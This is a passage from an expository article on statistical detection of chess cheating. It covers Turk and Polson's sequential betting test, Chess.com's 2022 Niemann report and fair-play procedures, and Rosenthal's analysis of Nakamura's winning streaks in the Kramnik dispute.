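If an official recalculates an ordinary z-score from the accumulated results after every game and acts as soon as it passes a fixed threshold, an honest player gets many chances to pass the threshold by luck. The player eventually will if the games go on long enough. Turk and Polson avoid this problem with a method designed for continuous monitoring, which can be interpreted simply as a bet.

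A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the player is not honest, staking the whole fortune on every game. Each game multiplies the fortune by

$$f(p) = \frac{1-p+p\ln p}{p(\ln p)^2}$$

This factor is 4.45 when the p-value is 0.01 and 0.64 when it is 0.5, so the gambler's fortune grows after an unusual game and shrinks after an ordinary one. Over honest games, the factor averages no more than 1, so the average final fortune can't exceed $1, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop.

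Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $100. If this happened more than 1% of the time with an honest player, the gambler's average final fortune would be more than $1, which is impossible. So the chance is at most 1%, however many games the player plays and however often the official looks. More generally, the running product for an honest player reaches 1/α with probability at most α, a result called Ville's inequality.

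The following figures come from one simulated match by a heavily assisted player, with a threshold of 100:

| Game | p-value | Factor | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | $2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | $2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | $2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | $45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | $28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | $30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | $17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | $11.95 |
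| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | $9.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | $172.64 |

Nearly all the growth comes from games 4 and 10. Game 10 was much more unusual than game 4, but they have the same factor because the collection contains 800 honest games, so no game can rank as rarer than about 1 in 800. This limit also prevents a single unusual game from producing a flag.

An official can also average several running products without weakening the guarantee, even if they are correlated. This would have been useful in the Tetimov case, where one of the four engines gave a different result from the rest, because an official could have averaged running products from all four and applied the usual threshold.

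### Results on simulated games

Turk and Polson tested the method on simulated games, each with 40 moves to analyse. In the simulation, the honest player plays worse when the current position is more complex, while the fully assisted player plays better when the previous position was more complex. A setting between 0 and 1 mixes the two patterns, with random noise added to both. The simulation keeps overall match rates similar, so the test must rely on timing.

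They ran 400 matches of up to 60 games at each setting. The table gives the sensitivity over a match and the AUC for a single game. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen assisted game gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Help (setting) | AUC for one game | Sensitivity over 60 games | Median games before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
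| Slight (0.15) | 0.53 | 0.8% | – |
| Mild (0.30) | 0.56 | 2.5% | – |
| Moderate (0.50) | 0.62 | 46% | 27 |
| Heavy (0.70) | 0.71 | 98% | 14 |

None of the 400 honest matches produced a flag. With 95% confidence, this puts the false positive rate for this simulated population below 0.75%.

The speed of detection depends on how fast the gambler's fortune typically grows. It grows by about 37% per game against the heavily assisted player, so it should reach $100 in 14.7 games, close to the median of 14. It grows by 3% per game against the moderately assisted player and should take about 158 games to reach $100. The matches that ended in a flag within 60 games needed an unusually favourable run of results. The fortune typically shrinks by about a quarter per game against an honest player.

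The settings don't correspond to a specific number of assisted moves, so Turk and Polson ran another simulation in which the player had help on a fixed number of the 40 moves in each game. Over a 40-game match, the test almost never caught help on five or fewer moves per game. It caught 15% of players with eight assisted moves, 79% with twelve and all with twenty. Help was therefore very hard to detect when it covered less than about a fifth to a third of moves. Keren's simulated cheats gained 140 to 255 points from help on one or two moves, far below that range.

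The 1% guarantee also applies to each player separately. Turk and Polson write at one point that officials can monitor any number of players without a correction, but this is wrong if officials flag each player whose own product reaches 100. In the earlier pool of 200 cheats and 9,800 honest players, the test would flag 196 of the cheats if they all used heavy help. It might also flag up to 98 honest players, so the odds that a flagged player cheated could be as low as 2 to 1. Turk and Polson are more cautious at the end of the paper, where they recommend taking the number of monitored players into account when choosing the threshold.

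A stricter threshold takes more games to reach. Matching the 1 in 94,000 false positive rate implied by FIDE's online threshold would require a product of 94,000, which takes about 37 games instead of 15 at the growth rate for heavy help. Matching the face-to-face threshold of 1 in 3.5 million would take about 48 games, or more than five nine-game tournaments.

Officials would also have to decide in advance when each product starts. After 60 honest games it has typically shrunk to about one forty-millionth of its starting value, so a player who then began using heavy help would need around 70 more games to reach the threshold of 100. Restarting the product for each tournament would solve this, but each restart gives an honest player another chance, of up to 1%, of being falsely flagged. Restarting it when someone begins to look suspicious would be worse, because the strange games would then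 count without the ordinary games that came before them.

### Whether it improves on Regan's test

Turk and Polson call their method a provable improvement on Regan's system. Their proof takes an honest game and rearranges which moves were good and which were bad, without changing the order of the positions. Regan's z-score depends only on totals, so the rearrangement cannot change it. In simulated games at the level of the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, the z-score was −1.05 both before and after the rearrangement, and its AUC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance. The new test had an AUC of 0.75 and caught 61% of the rearranged players over 40 games.

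A player who uses an engine but keeps the same average centipawn loss they would have had without help gains little by cheating. The centipawn losses in a game add up to roughly how much a player's moves worsen their position, so an unchanged average means the player has given away just as much. The timing of the losses can still matter, since half a pawn counts for more in some positions than in others. A player who takes one or two engine moves and otherwise plays normally lowers their total loss, but by too little to stand out.

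The new timing test also misses help that Regan's approach catches easily. When a simulated player had a little help on every move, the timing test had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 1.00 for a simple detector using match rate and average quality. For rearranged games, the timing test had an AUC of 0.95 and the simple detector 0.49. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.99 for a little help on every move and 0.94 for rearranged games, and Turk and Polson recommend using both kinds of evidence. Their simple detector is a rough substitute for Regan's full test, which they did not run.

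The high detection rates are less impressive given how the experiments simulate cheating. The formula that generates the games makes assisted players play better one move after a hard position, and the test then looks for that same pattern. The results show that the calculation works when cheats behave as assumed.

There is reason to doubt the assumption, because a person who consults an engine in a hard position will normally play its suggestion there, without waiting a turn. The paper defines complexity for the position before a move and quality for the move itself. In the small example above, a good move played in the hard position therefore gives *A* = 0. In general, *A* also averages zero if quality rises with the complexity of the current position. The area that pairs complexity with the count of engine matches could register help that comes without a delay. In the simulation, however,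 the other areas added little to *A*, which alone gave an AUC of 0.619 for moderate help, compared with 0.624 for all six areas.

Honest players might also show the delayed pattern. A player may spend a long time on a hard position, choose an imperfect move and then quickly play the good moves they worked out while thinking. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, found large differences in accuracy between quick and slow moves at the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which select challengers for the world titles. The players' average rating was 2627, but they performed at well over 3000 on moves that took less than five seconds and at only about 2200 on moves that took at least ten minutes. These figures don't measure what happens just after a hard position, but they show how much an honest player's accuracy can vary within a game.

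Turk and Polson simulated honest players with average errors similar to those of Carlsen, Awonder Liang and Hikaru Nakamura. They report that the test flagged one of 300 matches for the simulated Carlsen and none for the other two. They left the delayed pattern out of the simulations and did not analyse any of the grandmasters' own games, so the results cannot show whether the real players show that pattern.

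One proposal is to use Regan's model to generate the honest games for comparison. This would help with players who have few recorded games, since the model can work from a rating. But the model generates each move independently, and Regan's correction for dependence applies only to the final z-score. The generated games would therefore lack the runs of good moves found in honest play, and a real player could look suspicious for having such a run.

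Long-term monitoring also magnifies small errors in estimating a player's strength. Regan notes that chance variation in a total grows with the square root of the number of games, while the error from a wrong rating grows in direct proportion to the number of games. If an honest player matches the engine 52% of the time and the model expects 50%, the difference adds about 0.6 to the player's z-score after 200 moves and 3.8 after 9,000 moves, or 300 games with 30 usable moves each. Some players reach 300 games in half a year of Titled Tuesday alone, whereas Regan validated his model on samples of 4, 9 and 16 games.

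A running product's guarantee requires the comparison games to represent the player's current honest play, and Turk and Polson warn that improvement, new openings or a different time control could make innocent games look strange. The fortune usually declines against honest players, which leaves room for small errors. A larger error could make the average factor exceed 1, and checking after every game would then no longer be safe. The guarantee also assumes that games are independent, which may not hold when a player is tired or in form.

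Turk and Polson say the next step is to study real games with known engine help. Smerdon's tournament produced such data. Von Hippel counts 56 games, which give 112 records of one player's moves in one game, each labelled as assisted or honest. The simulated baseline needed a few hundred games to settle, so 14 games per player are too few to build a separate honest baseline for each person. The games could still show whether good moves by real cheats come in the hard position or one turn later.

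## Chess.com's 2022 report on Hans Niemann

The tests described so far rely mostly on the moves. A website that hosts games also has records of the time spent on each move, changes of browser window and the account's history. Chess.com used such records in its long 2022 report on the American grandmaster Hans Niemann.

On 4 September 2022 Niemann, then 19, beat the world champion Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup, an in-person tournament in St. Louis, ending Carlsen's run of 53 games without a loss. Carlsen withdrew the next day and posted a clip of a football manager saying he would be in big trouble if he spoke. The same day, Chess.com closed Niemann's account and cancelled his place in its Global Championship, which had $1 million in prizes. On 6 September Niemann admitted that he had cheated on the site when he was 12 and again, in "random games", when he was 16. He denied ever cheating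 in person or while streaming, and said he had not cheated in an event with prize money since he was 12.

Later that month Carlsen wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Chess.com published its 72-page *Hans Niemann Report* (2022) on 4 October. On 20 October Niemann sued Chess.com, its chief chess officer Danny Rensch, Carlsen, Carlsen's company Play Magnus and Hikaru Nakamura for at least $100 million. Chess.com was buying Play Magnus for about $83 million, and Niemann argued that the purchase gave it a financial interest in protecting Carlsen's reputation. Chess.com said Carlsen had played no part in its decisions.

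In *Niemann v. Carlsen* (2023), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri dismissed the antitrust claims. It declined jurisdiction over the defamation and other state-law claims, so it never ruled on whether the accusations were true. Niemann's lawyers planned to take the defamation claim to a state court, according to the Riverfront Times' *St. Louis Judge Dismisses $100M Suit Over Chess Cheating Allegations*, but the parties settled in August 2023. The Chess Drum's *Aftermath of Niemann/ agreement* (2023) notes that they did not disclose the terms. Chess.com restored Niemann's access to the site but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game.

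### The online games

Chess.com concluded that Niemann had likely cheated in more than 100 online games. The games listed in its table add up to 112. The table's last column gives Chess.com's Strength Score, a measure of how closely a player's moves resemble an engine's.

| Event or opponent | Date | Games played | Likely cheated in | Strength Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled Tuesday | 7 July 2015 | 9 | 9 | 74.04 |
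| Titled Tuesday | 4 April 2017 | 10 | 10 | 78.84 |
| PRO Chess League | 13 February – 2 March 2020 | 32 | 12 | 79.94 |
| Naroditsky | 11 April 2020 | 14 | 14 | 70.96 |
| Titled Tuesday | 16 June 2020 | 10 | 10 | 74.13 |
| Mekhitarian | 18 June 2020 | 16 | 16 | 85.59 |
| Paravyan | 19 June 2020 | 8 | 8 | 77.20 |
| Nepomniachtchi | 20 June 2020 | 7 | 7 | 76.93 |
| Stearman | 26 July 2020 | 10 | 10 | 73.25 |
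| Bok | 10 August 2020 | 6 | 6 | 62.87 |
| Titled Tuesday | 11 August 2020 | 10 | 10 | 77.04 |

If the table is right, Niemann's public account was wrong in several ways. He was 13 in April 2017, and he played the last 33 games on or after his 17th birthday. Five of the entries are organised events, and Chess.com says he was streaming during 25 of the games.

Regan agreed with Chess.com that Niemann had cheated online but disagreed about how often. TarjeiJS reports in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan's analysis put the number of games at 32 to 55. Chess.com's figure may be higher partly because it included every game played in ten of its eleven entries. If a player used an engine in only half the games of a match, counting the whole match would double the total. Even Regan's lower figure conflicts with Niemann's account, and FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission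 noted that the games were rated and that some took place after he had turned 17.

In his lawsuit, Niemann responded that recordings of his streams show he was not cheating, and that he lost or played badly in some of the games. A loss is weak evidence of innocence, since a player may use an engine only occasionally or face an opponent who is also cheating. Chess.com says Niemann faced such an opponent in the 2015 event.

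The report is also unclear about which games are at issue. It includes a letter that Rensch sent Niemann on 8 September 2022, and the dates in the letter differ from those in the table. The letter dates the Naroditsky match to 28 July and the Paravyan match to 25 July. It also lists an event on 2 June 2020 that is missing from the table. These may be different games or clerical errors, but a player can't answer an accusation without knowing which games it concerns.

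### The in-person games

Chess.com wrote that it knew of no concrete evidence that Niemann had ever cheated in person, against Carlsen or anyone else, and that he should not be banned from in-person chess. But the report also gave several pages of reasons for suspicion.

The report's main reason for suspicion about Niemann's in-person games was its claim that he had improved faster than any other top player in modern history. Between 2014 and 2022 his Strength Score in long in-person games rose by 2.67 a year, compared with 2.23 for Vincent Keymer and 1.61 for Alireza Firouzja. But Niemann had the lowest starting score of the twelve young players compared and finished sixth, so he must have risen faster than the players he overtook. Regan called the claim about the fastest rise "just wrong".

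Chess.com also found it odd that Niemann became a grandmaster at 17, later than the other twelve players under 25 in the world's top 50. In any group of 13, somebody has to be the latest. His rating had stalled twice on the way up, but the second stall overlapped with the pandemic. (Chess.com gives its length as 40 months, although the dates it lists are 28 months apart.)

Chess.com concluded that its statistics raised no "red flags" about Niemann's in-person play. His Strength Score in 2022 ranked sixth among 13 comparable players, he had fewer near-perfect games than most of them, and his play had not suddenly improved.

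It is easy to find a suspicious number in Niemann's results at the Sinquefield Cup. His Strength Score fell from 97.17 in the first three rounds to 86.31 in the other six, after the organisers had delayed the broadcast by 15 minutes to make outside help harder. No other player's score fell as much. However, Firouzja's score rose by more than Niemann's fell over the same rounds, and by then Niemann was at the centre of a worldwide scandal. Chess.com drew no conclusion from the change.

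The report also called Niemann's explanations of his win "bizarre". In an interview after the game, he suggested a move that loses a bishop and referred to a Carlsen game that doesn't exist. Such mistakes could come from a cheater who didn't understand his own moves or from a tired 19-year-old who misremembered.

Regan tested the Sinquefield Cup and 13 of Niemann's other in-person tournaments and found no statistical evidence of cheating. However, he roughly estimated that his test would have a fair chance of detecting a cheat only if the player had help on three moves per game over six to nine rounds. FIDE's commission accepted that statistics were very unlikely to reveal help on a single move, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*. Regan's result is therefore good evidence against heavy and sustained cheating, but little evidence against an occasional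 hint. The commission fined Carlsen for withdrawing but considered his suspicion reasonable because of the online cheating, according to FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*.

David Smerdon thought the report would move people's estimates of the chance that Niemann had cheated in person towards 50%, whether they started above or below it. Doggers (2022), in *Chess.com*, quotes him as saying that he started at 10% to 20%, while others were above 80%. A single piece of evidence normally moves both groups in the same direction, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but the report could surprise each group with a different finding. Niemann's defenders learned that he had probably cheated online much more than he admitted, and his accusers learned that Chess.com had no evidence about his in-person games.

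Smerdon thought the question might be resolved by a confession or physical evidence, or by Niemann continuing to rise towards a rating of 2750 under very strict security. Niemann's rating peaked at 2742 in May 2026, when he was 12th in the world, and ChessBase's *US Olympiad teams* (2026) reports his selection for the national team. A player that strong can sometimes beat Carlsen without help, which makes the 2022 result less surprising in hindsight but doesn't settle how he won.

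### Evidence from the website's records

The Strength Score measures move quality on a scale from 0 to 150. An engine playing alone usually scores 125 to 150, while the best humans sustain about 90 in long games. Chess.com treats a high score as a reason for its analysts, who include grandmasters, to review the games by hand.

The published scores prove little by themselves. Chess.com lists 24 anonymous grandmasters who confessed to cheating, with scores from 69.91 to 103.27. Nineteen of them scored above 80, but only one of the eleven entries for Niemann did. The important measure is how far a score exceeds the player's usual level at the same speed, and the table of online games doesn't give Niemann's usual level. The list also includes no honest grandmasters, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate from it. Good form, familiar openings or weak opponents could raise an honest player's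 score.

Analysts compare the time a player spent on a move with the move's difficulty. An instant reply in a position that should take minutes of thought is suspicious, and so is pausing for the same time before every move, easy or hard. But an honest player may reply instantly because they worked out the move during the opponent's turn, or pause over an easy move because of a distraction or a slow connection. Chess.com listed timing among its methods but published no move times for Niemann's online games, and it had no timing data for his in-person games.

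Rensch wrote in his letter that there was clear evidence that Niemann played much better when he was "toggling to a different screen" during his moves. This could be strong evidence because it compares a player with himself, so his rating doesn't matter, but the letter has no figures. Suppose a player matches the engine on 50% of 300 ordinary moves and on 65% of the moves during which he changed windows. The difference has a z-score of 2.6, which is unusual, if he changed windows during 100 moves, but only 1.3 if he did so during 20.

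A streamer has innocent reasons to change windows, such as reading the chat or adjusting the broadcast. These reasons don't explain better play, but the timing of the changes might. If Niemann changed windows mainly when the position was easy, his moves at those times would match the engine's more often. A fair comparison of his moves with and without window changes would have to use positions of similar difficulty.

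Chess.com closed Niemann's account in 2022, although it knew of no online cheating by him after August 2020. It cited his past cheating, his rapid rise, other players' suspicions and the game against Carlsen. Past cheating makes later cheating more likely, but it isn't evidence about any particular later game. An account's record can also mislead if somebody else has used the account.

**Private confessions.** Rensch says that Niemann confessed in a call on 12 August 2020, the day after the last event in the table, and explained that a higher rating would bring more viewers to his streams. Rensch asked him to put the admission in an email, but Niemann never did. The report reproduces later messages in which, Chess.com says, he acknowledged the cheating. KRDO reports that Niemann called the account of his confession false in his lawsuit. Even if he did confess, without a written list of games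 the confession wouldn't show that he admitted to cheating in all 112 games.

### Confessing for a second account

After the call, Rensch let Niemann open a new account with no mark against it and announce that he had chosen to close the old one. Chess.com offers many titled players a similar deal, and the report includes its emails from the summer of 2020 with another grandmaster, rated nearly 2700.

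In its first email, Chess.com told the grandmaster that it would not discuss the details without "at least some admission regarding our findings". It said he might get a new account, with his title and a paid membership, if he acknowledged his behaviour within 72 hours. He replied that he had never broken any rule. After he confirmed that he had played in the event himself, the site said it was certain he had used an engine at times and asked for a fuller confession. He then admitted to using help in five games. Chess.com's terms were a new username, a one-year ban from prize events and a lifetime ban if he cheated again.

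Chess.com had not told Niemann which games it suspected, and a member of staff wrote that his confession matched their review "more or less". Withholding the evidence let staff compare the confession with their own findings, but it also leaves an innocent player with nothing specific to rebut. The staff congratulated one another and took the confession as a good sign for their detection system. Confessions obtained this way can't show how often the system accuses innocent people, especially if players who refuse to confess aren't counted.

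### The argument over secrecy

Chess.com says it can't publish its methods because cheaters would read them too. Its automatic detection system uses more than 100 factors, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The Harvard statistician Natesh Pillai reviewed the algorithms in 2016 and confirmed that they worked as intended, and the US Chess federation endorsed the system in 2020 after its own review. Chess.com has also given dozens of titled players a tour of the system, and those whose praise it quotes signed non-disclosure agreements.

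An accused player needs to see the evidence in their own case, even if outside checks show that the system is sensible. On 8 September 2022 Rensch tweeted that Chess.com had shared detailed evidence with Niemann, but Niemann alleges that it never did. The letter of the same date lists events and says the site is "prepared to present strong statistical evidence", but contains no statistics.

The federal court did not resolve this dispute. In a passage that ChessBase quotes, it found that Niemann had not plausibly alleged that the site's rules, "whether fair or not as applied to Niemann", harmed competition.

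In his own FIDE case, Carlsen could contest the evidence because Regan had explained what his test could miss. Carlsen argued that it would overlook a single decisive hint, and the commission agreed. Niemann had no comparable way to challenge the window-change evidence. Chess.com could have given him the number of moves involved and his match rate in each group without explaining how it detects a window change. Some methods may need to stay secret, but that is a poor reason to withhold results about the accused player's own games.

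Secrecy can also lead people to imagine evidence that doesn't exist. In a Netflix documentary released in April 2026, Carlsen said he felt Chess.com had "gaslit" him into thinking it had proof that Niemann had cheated in person.

### Closures, appeals and Lichess

Chess.com generally closes titled players' accounts without announcing why, although its rules allow it to publicly label any account as closed for cheating. Private closure protects a wrongly accused professional from disgrace, but opponents may never learn they lost to a cheater, and outsiders can't check whether the site treats all players alike. Niemann complained that other players with past bans were still allowed into the Global Championship.

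Lichess, the main non-profit alternative, is open-source, so anyone can read its published code. Its *Terms of Service* define cheating broadly, as using anything other than one's own knowledge to gain an advantage over another user. Lichess publicly marks the accounts of suspected cheats, which is more transparent than closing them quietly but can hurt an innocent player before anyone has heard an appeal. On the site's forum, the user I1976Freedom complained of a public mark, an invitation to appeal that seemed to require a confession, and no reply after 48 hours. Another user answered that mistaken bans happen often and that moderators get hundreds of appeals a day. These forum posts don't measure error rates, but they illustrate that open code is little help to a player who can't get an answer about their own case.

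In its 2022 report on Hans Niemann, Chess.com estimated that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat. It had nearly 100 million members at the time, so that would be at most 140,000 people. *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, by TarjeiJS, put closures at 0.3% of active users, but its monthly figure is now too low. The site closed 152,000 accounts in January 2026 alone, or 0.52% of active users, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2026). The March *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports 130,000 closures, including 18 titled players. Some people open several accounts and the site has grown since the Niemann report, but the report's estimate still looks much too low.

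Neither update includes a false positive rate. The January figures imply about 29 million active users, so if the site wrongly closed one honest account in 10,000 each month, it would close about 2,900 honest accounts, or 2% of all closures. It granted only about 19 appeals a month in the first three months of 2025, so either its error rate is far below one in 10,000 or most wrongly closed accounts stay closed.

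### Cameras and device checks

Chess.com now tries to observe players directly in prize events. Since September 2025, players in these events have had to use Proctor, Chess.com's monitoring software, which runs on Mac and Windows computers but not on phones. They also need a second camera, and most use their phone. Staff can ask to see a player's display settings, to check for extra monitors, and can ask anyone to take off their headphones. The site records sound and video for later review.

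Chess.com says Proctor is mandatory in all prize events, but its table of requirements for streamers still lists the Speed Chess Championship and several fast events as exempt. Players who stream the Global Championship must delay their broadcast by 60 seconds, but Titled Tuesday requires no delay.

Recordings can help an honest player as well as expose a cheat. If the software logs that a player switched windows, the video may show whether they were reading chat messages or looking at a chessboard.

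## Vladimir Kramnik's accusations and the 2026 FIDE ruling

In 2006, a rival's team compared Vladimir Kramnik's moves with an engine's. In 2023, he became the best-known accuser in online chess. He had no access to Chess.com's records of timing or window changes, so he based his accusations on results and moves, and he posted his findings with the players' names. In July 2026, FIDE banned him for how he had made these accusations.

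### What Kramnik published

In November 2023, Kramnik used his Chess.com blog to draw attention to a run of 46 blitz games, played with three minutes per player, in which Hikaru Nakamura had won 45 and drawn one. "I believe that everyone would find this interesting," he said, according to *Professor Finds Nakamura's Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*. He did not explicitly accuse Nakamura of cheating.

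Chess.com suspended Kramnik's blog that year over his comments about various players, and he moved to X. There he focused on Chess.com's Titled Tuesday event, according to the complaint summarised in FIDE's July 2026 decision, *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*. He called the event "Cheating Tuesdays". On 17 May 2024 he posted a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays" and added "Enjoy".

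FIDE's Fair Play Commission reviewed Kramnik's posts and videos and found that he relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. An accuracy score measures how close a player's moves come to a chess engine's choices. Like the number of moves that match the engine's, it rises when the positions are easy or the opponents are weak.

A player's performance rating is the rating at which their result would have been expected. It becomes very unstable when someone wins nearly every game. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) reproduces a table in which Kramnik put Nakamura's performance at 3627, compared with an actual rating of 3300. The opponents' average rating was 2933. It is not clear how Kramnik got 3627, because the usual formula gives 3717 for 45.5 points out of 46. If Nakamura had drawn one more game instead of winning it, the formula would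 have given 3594, and if he had won all 46, the result would have been infinite.

### Counting long streaks

A run of at least 46 wins consists of a game the player fails to win, followed by 46 wins. If the chance of winning each game is *p*, the expected number of such runs in *N* games is about

$$N(1-p)p^{46}$$

For an illustrative 35,000 games, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of winning each game | Expected runs of at least 46 wins |
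|---|---|
| 75% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.24 |
| 85% | 3 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 95% | 165 |

A player who wins 80% of the time will probably never have such a run, while one who wins 90% of the time should have more than two dozen. Under the rating formula, a player should score 80% against opponents rated about 240 points lower and 90% against opponents rated about 380 points lower. Lowering the usual opponent's rating by 140 points therefore raises the expected number of such runs more than a hundredfold.

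Nakamura's run included a draw, which makes it less remarkable than 46 straight wins. If 5% of games end in draws, a player is three to four times as likely to get through a given stretch of 46 games with no losses and at most one draw as to win all 46.

Using a player's average win rate can also be badly misleading. Nakamura had won 79% of his games on Chess.com. If he had a 79% chance of winning every game, he would be expected to have only about 0.14 runs of 46 wins in 35,000 games. If he instead won 95% of half his games and 63% of the other half, and played the two halves in separate sessions, his average would be the same but he would be expected to have about 83 such runs. A sound calculation has to use the opponent's rating in each game.

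### Rosenthal's simulations

Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, did this for Nakamura's whole record. Chess.com's chief executive, Erik Allebest, asked him for an independent analysis and supplied the results of 293,047 games by seven top players. He took no payment. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, first estimated how rating differences translate into results. For White, rated *A*, against Black, rated *B*, the expected score came out as

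$$S = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(A-B+18)/381}}$$

The 18 accounts for White's small advantage from moving first. A second curve gives the chance of a draw, which is about 12% between equally rated players and falls as the rating gap grows. The chance of a win is *S* minus half the chance of a draw.

He also checked whether Nakamura had hot streaks, in which one unexpectedly good result makes another more likely. Once he allowed for the ratings, he found almost no correlation between successive games. A positive correlation would have made long runs more likely.

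Nakamura had played 57,421 games between January 2014 and July 2024, with an average rating advantage of 400 points. On 22 December 2018 he won 116 games in a row, but his rating averaged 3017 and his opponents' averaged 1526, the level of an ordinary club player. For each run, Rosenthal calculated the chance that an honest player with Nakamura's ratings would do at least as well in the same games. The chance was about 1 in 8 for the longest run, of 121 games, and 1 in 521 for the 46 games that Kramnik had picked out.

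Several other runs were less likely than that. The least likely, with a probability of 1 in 6,943, was a run of 41 games in March 2020 against opponents with an average rating of 3008.

To account for the large number of games, Rosenthal simulated all 57,421 of them 10,000 times, using the real opponents and random results. In 45% of these simulated careers, the least likely run was at least as unlikely as Nakamura's. He made the same comparison for the second through 21st least likely runs. The most unusual result was that Nakamura had four runs with chances of 1 in 2,437 or less. This happened in 12.3% of the simulated careers, so it gives little reason for suspicion.

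### Kramnik's criticisms

Kramnik responded to Rosenthal's early reports with two videos, according to Rosenthal's account in Mapping Ignorance's *Statistics and the world of online chess drama*. He objected to combining games played at different speeds, argued that Nakamura's own games should not help set the standard for judging him, and asked for runs shorter than 30 games to count. Rosenthal thought some of these points were legitimate, lowered the minimum to 25 games and repeated the analysis. The last column below compares the contested run with the run of the same rank in each simulated career.

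| Games and curves used | Chance of the 46-game run | Its rank among Nakamura's least likely runs | Simulated careers with an equally unlikely run at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 57,421 games | 1 in 521 | 11th | 26% |
| 35,449 three-minute games | 1 in 231 | 6th | 94.5% |
| The same games, curves estimated without Nakamura | 1 in 192 | 6th | 98% |

The changes Kramnik asked for made the run look more ordinary. In the last two versions, Nakamura had fewer very unlikely runs than most simulated honest players. The model may therefore be slightly wrong, but in a direction that does not support the accusation.

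Kramnik also asked why Magnus Carlsen had so few streaks. Carlsen had one run with a chance below 1 in 200, whereas Nakamura had 21. But Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, with an average rating advantage of 242 points.

In his later defence before FIDE, Kramnik said his critics had misunderstood the method, which looked for "overperforming streaks" and not just winning streaks. The distinction is fair, because Rosenthal compares results with ratings only within runs that contain no losses and at most one draw. Kramnik had also highlighted a 66-7-5 record over five hours of play, which Rosenthal's definition would have split into shorter runs. The same kind of simulation could test such a record, provided the rule for selecting the games did not depend on their results.

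A more serious weakness is that the calculation takes Nakamura's rating as given. If he had cheated steadily for years, his rating would have risen and his streaks would look normal. Excluding his games when estimating the curves doesn't solve this, because his rating still goes into the formula. If all 46 opponents were rated 366 points below him, roughly the average gap in Kramnik's table, and his rating were 100 points too high, an honest run like this would be about fifty times less likely than the three-minute formulas give. Rosenthal did not investigate whether the rating was inflated. He notes that a player who cheated in every second game might have no long streaks, so his analysis can rule out the streaks as evidence of cheating but can't show that Nakamura was honest.

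### The Bayesian calculation

Maharaj and colleagues tried to answer the question directly, by calculating the chance that Nakamura was innocent given the run. They started from a remark by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, that about one online player in 10,000 cheats. They estimated that an honest Nakamura had a 2.86% chance of such a run and assumed that a cheat would certainly produce one. The odds of innocence are then 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, which is a chance of 99.65%. If one player in 500 cheats, the chance falls to 93.5%. (Their closing discussion gives 99.9%, which doesn't match their calculation.)

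Their 2.86% figure is too high because it uses Nakamura's expected score as his chance of winning, although part of that score comes from draws, and treats 45 wins and a loss the same as 45 wins and a draw. With Rosenthal's figure of 1 in 231, the chance that Nakamura is innocent would be 97.7% if one player in 10,000 cheats and 68% if one in 500 does. If 2% of players cheat, as Regan estimates for online chess, it would be below 20%.

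That would be alarming if Kramnik had picked the 46 games before they were played. Nakamura replied at the time that Kramnik had cherry-picked them from a much longer record. Maharaj and colleagues call this reply a fallacy because, under the likelihood principle, the reason for stopping data collection should not affect how one interprets the data. But Nakamura was objecting to how Kramnik had selected the games. Answering that objection requires using Nakamura's whole record and estimating how often a record like his contains a run like this.

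In Rosenthal's simulations of the three-minute games, at least 94.5% of honest careers contained a run this unlikely. Even if every cheater had one too, finding it would multiply the odds of guilt by at most 1/0.945, or about 1.06. If Nakamura's rating is right, we can learn almost nothing from the run about whether he cheated, whatever the base rate of cheating.

Separately, Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play*.

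### The complaints to FIDE

FIDE's Management Board filed a complaint against Kramnik on 10 November 2025, three weeks after the death of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular streamer whom Kramnik had repeatedly criticised. The Fair Play Commission added its own complaint in December, after asking Kenneth Regan, David Smerdon and the chess statistician Jeff Sonas to review Kramnik's claims.

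All the experts agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with honest play. Regan and Sonas endorsed Rosenthal's method and rejected Kramnik's criticisms of it. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks "entirely consistent with normal statistical variations". This comparison shows how common such streaks are among similar players, but it would miss cheating that was widespread in the group.

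Regan, Smerdon and Sonas also considered accuracy scores and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct. Regan tested Nakamura's and Naroditsky's games in Titled Tuesday and found no evidence of cheating. His test is weak at detecting occasional help, and most of those games are not among the 46 in Nakamura's run, since a Titled Tuesday lasts only about ten rounds.

The commission asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. It said Kramnik had persistently harassed Nakamura, Naroditsky and the Czech grandmaster David Navara, had targeted children as young as ten, and had continued after warnings that his claims lacked credible evidence. He had also filed formal complaints against Rosenthal.

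### Kramnik's defence

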